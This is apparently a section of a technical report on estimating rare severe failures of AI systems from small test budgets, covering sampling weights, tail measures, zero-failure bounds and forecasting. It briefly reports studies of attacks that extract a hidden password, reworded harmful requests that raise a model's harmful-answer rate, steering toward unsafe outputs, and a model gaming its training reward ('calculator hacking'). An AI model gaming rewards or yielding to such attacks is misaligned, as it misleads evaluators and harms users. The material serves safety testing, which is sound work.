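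Berrada and colleagues traced their strongest surrogate's poor performance on a set of film reviews to wrong labels. They inspected the 45 reviews with the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabelled. A wrong label makes a confident, correct answer look like a serious error. If the surrogate predicted no error on such a case, the case had a low chance of selection and therefore a large weight.

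The same problem would be worse with rare severe failures. If an automated judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 1,000 as severe, the unflagged part of the running pool would appear to contain about 9.5 extra severe cases, nearly as many as the whole pool really has. A person should therefore read every answer that has both a severe label and a large weight.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also found that uniform sampling beat LURE on two image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted losses poorly. Their method starts with a second model's predictions for the whole pool and uses the weighted results to correct them. It matched or beat uniform sampling on both datasets. The method helps when the predictions are good, because the weights then multiply only small errors. If the second model predicted that a severe failure would be harmless, the weight would still multiply nearly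 all of that failure's harm.

An evaluator usually runs the procedure only once, so the likely error has to be estimated from that run. Berrada and colleagues did this by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Intervals meant to contain the true size of the error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most set-ups once there were 100 labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that resampling this way treats the results as independent, although each selection depends on earlier ones.

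Severe cases are also rare enough that about 16% of even splits contain none. Resampling one of those splits can never produce a severe case, so the interval would be far too narrow.

### How much the severity scale decides

The sampling design determines the sampling weights, but severity weights are a value judgment. The table shows the running pool with three values for the harm of a severe failure. The last column gives the standard deviation of estimated mean harm under the even split.

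| Harm of a severe failure | Mean harm | Share of harm from severe failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.059 | 17% | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.149 | 67% | 0.149 |
| 1,000 | 1.049 | 95% | 1.48 |

Raising the assigned harm from 100 to 1,000 multiplies mean harm by seven, even though the system behaves the same. It also makes the estimate less precise relative to its size, because nearly all of it now depends on ten cases.

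The scale can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose a second system has 900 mild failures and four severe ones. It does more total harm than the first system if a severe failure counts as 10 mild ones, but less if it counts as 100. The totals are equal when a severe failure counts as about 68 mild ones. An evaluator who reports this break-even weight, along with the estimated number of failures at each level of severity, lets readers apply their own judgment.

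Weights on a narrow scale hardly change the estimate. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave questions about building rules a weight of 3 if they concerned life safety, 2 if they concerned compliance and 1 otherwise. The weights changed the measured error rate by about 4%, out of a possible maximum of about 17%. In 87 of 95 runs, chance could explain the difference. The errors were spread fairly evenly over the three levels, but the result could not have changed much even if they had been strongly concentrated in the life-safety questions.

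The choice of which answers the scale counts as harmless can matter as much as the ratios. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared a strict definition of failure (harmful answers only) with broader ones that added first failures to refuse and then gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers, while Gemma 3N E4B produced almost none but failed to refuse in about 14%. The comparison between the two models therefore depended on the definition.

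The scale should also include refusals and omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice from AI systems on cases that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, yet a scale that treated silence as harmless would give a perfect safety score to a system that never answered.

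### Averaging only the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst share $q$ of cases. With the cases sorted from most to least harmful,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{j=1}^{qN}h_{(j)}$$

The worst 1% of the running pool is 100 cases, made up of ten severe failures and 90 mild ones. Their total harm is 1,090, so the conditional value at risk is 10.9.

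Tied scores can distort this measure. *SHARP*, which uses it to compare social harms across models, sets a threshold at the start of the worst 5% of prompts and averages the scores of all prompts at or above it. This works for a finely graded scale. In the running pool, exactly 95% of cases pass, so the threshold would be zero and the average would cover the whole pool, giving 0.149 instead of the true worst-5% average of 2.98. When there are only a few levels of harm, the evaluator should average exactly the required number of cases, even if that means including only some of those with tied scores.

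The measure describes the tail well only if the subset includes cases from it. The worst 1% of a random subset of 200 is two cases. In the 82% of draws with no severe case, both are almost always mild failures, which gives an estimate of 1. With one severe case, the estimate is 50.5.

The even split does better. The evaluator sorts the selected cases by harm and counts down from the worst until their sampling weights add up to 100. Each flagged severe case counts as five of those 100, so the estimate is about 6 if the evaluator finds one, 10.9 with two and about 16 with three. But one severe failure among the unflagged runs counts as 95 of the 100 and raises the estimate to at least 95. Evaluators who use a measure that focuses on the worst cases therefore still need to sample those cases well.

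### From the test mix to the deployment mix

The exposure weight of condition $k$, such as driving in rain, is its share of deployment, $d_k$, divided by its share of the pool, $r_k$. The evaluator can calculate $r_k$ exactly but usually has to estimate $d_k$.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, deal with this problem for self-driving cars. They combine five factors, such as weather and type of road, into 32 driving conditions. To estimate how common each condition is, they combine observed counts with a prior guess:

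$$\hat d_k=\frac{n_0\,g_k+c_k}{n_0+n}$$

Here $c_k$ of the $n$ observations belong to condition $k$, $g_k$ is the guessed share of that condition, and the guess counts as much as $n_0$ observations. The method uses a range of guesses instead of one and reports the lowest and highest results.

Suppose 1% of the requests in a usage log resemble the flagged cases. The evaluator's guesses for the true share range from 0.5% to 5%, and each guess gets as much weight as 10 to 100 logged requests.

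| Requests in the log | Of the flagged kind | Estimated share in use | Mean harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.75–3.0% | 0.067–0.110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.95–1.4% | 0.071–0.079 |

The larger log makes the guess matter much less, but these ranges reflect only the choice of guess. Chance in the log adds further uncertainty, since one request in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from below 0.1% to about 5%. The table also assumes that the evaluator knows the exact mean harm of flagged and unflagged cases, which 200 runs can't establish.

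Exposure weights correct only for differences between the conditions the evaluator distinguishes. If the flagged cases in the pool are tricky versions written by experts, ordinary requests of the same kind may fail far less often. The estimate will then overstate the harm even if the weight for the whole group is correct. No weight can correct for a condition that occurs in use but has no cases in the pool.

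Even real traffic doesn't guarantee accurate rates. Williams and colleagues made forecasts by replaying past conversations, and these were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues separated the causes of the largest errors and found that most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the tools behaved, rather than from the mix of requests. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. An evaluator who has estimated exposure carefully may therefore gain more from making the test environment realistic than from refining the weights.

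## What can be said about severe failures that the subset does not contain?

About 82% of random draws of 200 cases from the running pool contain no severe case, and weighting the drawn cases cannot correct for this. A random draw with no severe cases still puts an upper bound on how common they are, but with a few hundred runs that bound is loose. A tighter bound requires an assumption about how the unseen failures relate to the cases already run.

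### The limit after a clean result

If a share $p$ of the pool is severe, the chance that $n$ independent random draws include no severe case is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this *rule of three* in 1983 for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

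If 200 sampled cases contain no severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is about 1.5%, or 149 of the 10,000 cases in the pool. The exact calculation for draws without repeats gives 147. The pool actually contains ten. At a harm of 100 each, 149 severe cases would by themselves put mean harm at 1.49, ten times the true figure. Lowering the bound to ten cases would take about 2,600 sampled cases with no severe failures.

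The bound covers only failures that a run would reveal. If the judge misses a quarter of severe failures, 200 clean runs are compatible with about 198 severe cases, not 149. If instead the judge catches every failure but each severe case fails in only 30% of its runs, the number is about 500.

The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated random draws. If the pool had more than 149 severe cases, fewer than 5% of draws would contain none. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the pool has 149 or fewer, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that evaluators should state such beliefs openly instead of relying on cautious limits, which can lead to poor decisions when someone later uses them.

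The expected number of severe cases in the running pool depends on the evaluator's starting belief. An evaluator who treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible would expect about 50 severe cases after 200 clean runs. Another standard "neutral" starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, gives an estimate of about 25. If experience with similar systems suggests ten severe cases, and the evaluator trusts that experience as much as 1,000 runs, the clean result lowers the expected number from ten to about eight. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the earlier experience, so the evaluator has to justify relying on that experience.

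### Uneven and fixed selections

Reserving runs for cases that a screen flags makes severe failures easier to find but weakens the bound if none are found. The table uses the screen that flags 500 cases, including eight of the ten severe ones.

| Split of 200 runs | Chance of a clean result | Severe cases the pool could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 82% | about 149 |
| 63 flagged, 137 unflagged | 33% | about 205 |
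| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 16% | about 280 |
| 200 flagged | 2% | 9,500 or more |

The bound has to hold even if every severe case is unflagged. In the even split, only 100 runs cover the 9,500 unflagged cases, so the limit is about 3% of 9,500, or 280. Adding separate 95% bounds for each group would give 291 instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding such bounds makes the total more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

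These limits don't account for how well the screen detects severe cases. If the evaluator had good reason to think that the screen flags at least half of them, an even split that found no severe cases would lower the limit to about 24 cases. Evidence for that would have to come from severe failures in earlier systems, because the 200 runs included no severe case to check the screen against.

We can't calculate such a bound for a subset chosen by a fixed rule, such as standard clustering or farthest-point selection. The calculation uses the probability that a random draw would miss the severe cases, and a fixed rule involves no random draw. Even if the subset contains no severe cases, all 9,800 unselected cases could be severe.

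Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about deployment. If failures occur only in a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of real use, the test will probably find no failures and the deployed system will fail often. Only an assumption that links the test to real use can rule this out. For farthest-point selection, the assumption might be that harm changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If no case in the subset caused harm and the covering radius were $r$, the harm of every other case would then be at most $Lr$. But a request to delete a test database and a request to delete the live one would break that assumption, because they are almost identical but differ greatly in harm.

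The evaluator can bound the number of severe failures outside the subset by choosing some of the test cases at random. Suppose a fixed rule selects 150 cases and another 50 are drawn at random from the remaining 9,850. If none of those 50 fails severely, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 570 of the 9,850 would.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how well a clean result separates a worrying failure rate $p_1$ from an acceptable one $p_0$. The answer is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

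$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

If 520 prompts, the number in the benchmark AdvBench, produce no severe failures, that result is 0.77 times as likely under a failure rate of 0.001 as under a rate of 0.0005. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. For rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls to 7%.

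*False certification* occurs when a system with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean result. The table shows how quickly the required number of prompts grows as failures become rarer. The last column gives the number needed for the result to shift the odds by a factor of 100 from the given rate towards half that rate. By Kaur's reasoning, a regulator needs this much evidence if the two rates start out equally likely and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

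| Failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts are all clean | Prompts to keep false certification below 5% | Prompts to shift the odds by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can support useful claims about common harms but not about rare, catastrophic ones. In the running example, severe cases make up 0.1% of the pool, so 200 runs are far too few to support a claim about them. If those runs include no severe cases, the odds that the pool contains ten rather than five fall by only about 10%.

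Kaur also calculates that, at a failure rate of 1%, 520 clean prompts are stronger evidence than a single observed failure. A system with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate of 0.5%. The comparison concerns only how often a system fails. A single reproduced severe failure shows that the system can fail severely, and no number of clean runs can show that it can't.

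When running enough prompts is impractical, a better search for failures may help more than a larger benchmark. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break 90% of dangerously flawed systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team can't break a system, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.11. Matching that with a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a severe failure, assuming failure rates of 0.001 for dangerous systems and 0.0005 for acceptable ones. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure to break this one would be much weaker evidence of safety, with a ratio of 0.67.

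These percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure the real ones. The evaluator would measure the first by running the same search on models with a known flaw. Each search counts as one trial, even if the team sends hundreds of prompts, because later prompts depend on the answers to earlier ones.

### Similar prompts count for less

Kaur's numbers assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest. Benchmark authors often write many variants of the same template, which tend to pass or fail together. If each template has $m$ variants and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is roughly

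$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. If variants of the same template always gave the same result, 200 prompts from 20 templates would provide only as much information as 20 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate after finding no failures would be 14% instead of 1.5%. Kaur warns that using this effective number of prompts in the formulas above gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the correlation.

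Correlation between cases doesn't affect the limit of 149 when the draw is random and the pool is fixed. Ten severe cases are equally likely to all be left out whether they are near-copies or unrelated. Correlation matters once the evaluator treats the pool as a sample of something larger, such as all the requests users might make.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

An evaluator can learn more from each run by making failures more common during the test. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer to a single request by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model, with the same kind of reweighting as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate*:

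$$\hat P(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_j\mid c)}{q(x_j\mid c)}\,h(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is one of $k$ answers to request $c$, $p$ is its probability under the original model, and $q$ is its probability under the altered model. The value of $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ weights answers in the same way that a sampling weight weights cases.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so 20% of the time. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

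Angell and colleagues built the altered model with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. Strong steering produces harmful answers more often, but the original model may hardly ever write those answers, in which case they add little to the estimate. They therefore mixed the altered model's word choices with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few words. They tuned the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests.

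The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests whose 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it did not test the method's much smaller estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

The evaluator needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. In long agent runs, each run's weight in the estimate would be a product of ratios from every step, so a few runs could easily dominate the estimate.

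Their estimates also suggest that when a group's representative passes, this may be little evidence that a case with the same meaning in different words would pass too. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's chance rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such jumps somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest versions produced harmful answers sooner.

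In the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the predictions of the original model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version that no longer refuses, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate and extend it to the original model. If the compliance rate fell from 30% to 3% to 0.3% in equal steps towards the original, the line would predict 0.03% at the next step.

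They tested this on requests from a set of 200 that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method separated requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered, and did so as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. That measure depends only on how the requests rank, so it would be the same if every predicted rate were ten times too low. The post also reports better results than reweighting, but its version of reweighting sampled from the unrefusing model without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used. These results are preliminary because they come from one small model and there is no theoretical reason for the straight line.

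### Learning which inputs fail

When failures depend on the input, an evaluator can look for patterns in the inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. A few values often accounted for most of the failures. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers came from versions where a particular fraction was 2/7.

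They used the *cross-entropy method*, which learns a sampling distribution $Q$ in rounds. It starts from the uniform distribution $P$. After each round, it gives each value of a blank in the problem a new probability based on how often that value appeared among the failures:

$$Q'(v)=\frac{\sum_{j\in F}w_j\,\mathbf{1}[z_j=v]}{\sum_{j\in F}w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{P(Z_j)}{Q(Z_j)}$$

$F$ is the set of failures in that round, $Z_j$ is a complete version of the problem, and $z_j$ is its value for the blank in question. The weights stop values from gaining probability just because earlier rounds oversampled them. Each round moves $Q$ only a tenth of the way to $Q'$, which limits the effect of one unusual round. After ten rounds, the program draws 10% to 50% of its samples uniformly and the rest from $Q$, then averages the results, multiplying each failure by its weight. With 10% uniform draws, no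 weight can exceed 10.

This took up to 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely, but that figure comes from one model on one problem. The largest reduction for any other combination of model and problem was a factor of about 17, many were below 3, and a few combinations showed no reduction. Most of the precise estimates were for failure rates of about 0.01% to 0.1%, which is higher than the 0.001% that "five nines" refers to.

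Much of the saving depends on what counts as a failure. The model answered each question several times, and only a wrong majority vote counted. On the problem with the largest saving, the saving factor was about 1 (no saving) with four answers per vote, 3 with eight and 156 with sixteen. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the predictable ones, which are easier to target. This definition suits a mathematics system that uses voting, but an agent that deletes a customer's records in one run out of ten does severe harm that a majority vote would not count as a failure.

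The method also needs failures to update $Q$, so a round without any leaves $Q$ unchanged. With 200 runs in the running pool and only severe failures counted, there is an 82% chance that all ten rounds pass without an update. Kim and colleagues used at least 500 questions per round and left out model-problem combinations with too few failures. When failures are spread over many inputs, as may happen with a weak model, $Q$ can't improve much on uniform sampling.

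### What a shifted sample can guarantee

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar approach for vehicles and drones that produces an upper bound instead of an estimate. The test uses a surrogate to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then samples heavily near it while still drawing a share of runs from normal operating conditions. After reweighting, the evaluator can state, for example with 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is below some value. In simulations of a car following another and a drone holding its height, this gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling. DNV stresses that the bound holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic.

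If the shifted sample turns up no failures at all, its guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary random draw. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the runs is uniform and the rest follow the learned distribution. Severe cases might all lie where the learned distribution never samples, so only the uniform runs could find them. The 95% limit is then about

$$\frac{3}{\lambda n}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and 200 runs, the limit is 15% of the pool, ten times the limit after a random draw that finds no failures. Shifted sampling can greatly improve an estimate once the evaluator knows where failures occur, but it can't show that there are none elsewhere.

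### Extrapolating from the highest observed risks

A test without failures may still show how close the system came to failing. Jones and colleagues use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure, to forecast the highest probability among many more queries. They assume that if the highest probability rises between 100 and 1,000 queries, the trend continues as queries are added.

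They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the upper tail of such scores often has a simple shape. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is that share and $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

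$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

and $\exp(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)})$ turns it back into a probability. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is therefore an exponent of −2.7, or about one in 460, and for 100,000 queries it is about one in 60.

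Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

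Some forecasts must have been very far off, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests forecast the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword. The forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in 75% of cases. Such a test needs tens of thousands of answers for even a few hundred queries, which is far beyond a budget of 200 runs unless reweighting reduces the number.

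Angell and colleagues combined the two methods and found that their estimates on one set of requests predicted the worst risk in another. But they divided the 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for the simulated deployment. Each original request had 25 versions, so practically every one in the deployment set also had a version in the evaluation set, which means the estimates were tested on new wordings more than on new kinds of request.

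### When the worst kind of case is missing

Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a small evaluation may contain none of the riskiest kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}$$

$T$ is chance variation in the few highest scores, and it usually makes the forecast too high. $C$ arises when the tail curves instead of following a straight line, and it can have either sign. $G$ is zero or positive. It arises when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of query that the evaluation lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. For some tail shapes, the remainder is as large as the chance variation.

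In the running pool, a random draw of 200 usually contains only ordinary cases. If the severe cases are different in kind, the line fitted to that draw describes how risk grows among ordinary cases, and extending it can't reveal the severe ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum created such a situation using a model whose instructions contained a password it must not reveal. Attacks optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation of 44 prompts therefore had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained some. When they drew the evaluation only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment from the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

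They also tried real user prompts labeled as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The evaluation may have lacked a particular kind of prompt, but a curved tail could have the same effect. Either way, an evaluator relying on the forecast would have been too optimistic.

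Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its highest risks follow a straight line. In the password test, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. An early version without safeguards also made the forecast more accurate, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. The training needs large sets of prompts that already include the rare kind, so it can't prepare a forecast for an attack nobody has thought of.

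### Failures outside the pool

Even running all 10,000 cases would miss failures that no case in the pool can trigger. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a benchmark covers what users will ask. The comparison shows little about how well the benchmarks match real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

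The evaluator can at least estimate an upper limit on the share of real use that the pool leaves out. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen requests from a usage log and find none of a kind missing from the pool. By the rule of three, such requests make up at most about 0.1% of the log's traffic. If each caused the full severe harm of 100, together they would add at most about 0.1 to mean harm, which is two thirds of the total for the pool in the running example. At a million requests a day, up to about 1,000 a day could be of a kind the evaluator never tested.

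Reading a request usually takes less work than running an agent on it, so reading 3,000 requests may be feasible when 3,000 test runs are not. But reviewers have to recognise unfamiliar kinds of failure, and a log from before release can't include attacks that people invent later. Some dangers, such as the open internet connection in the Anthropic incidents, don't appear in the request.
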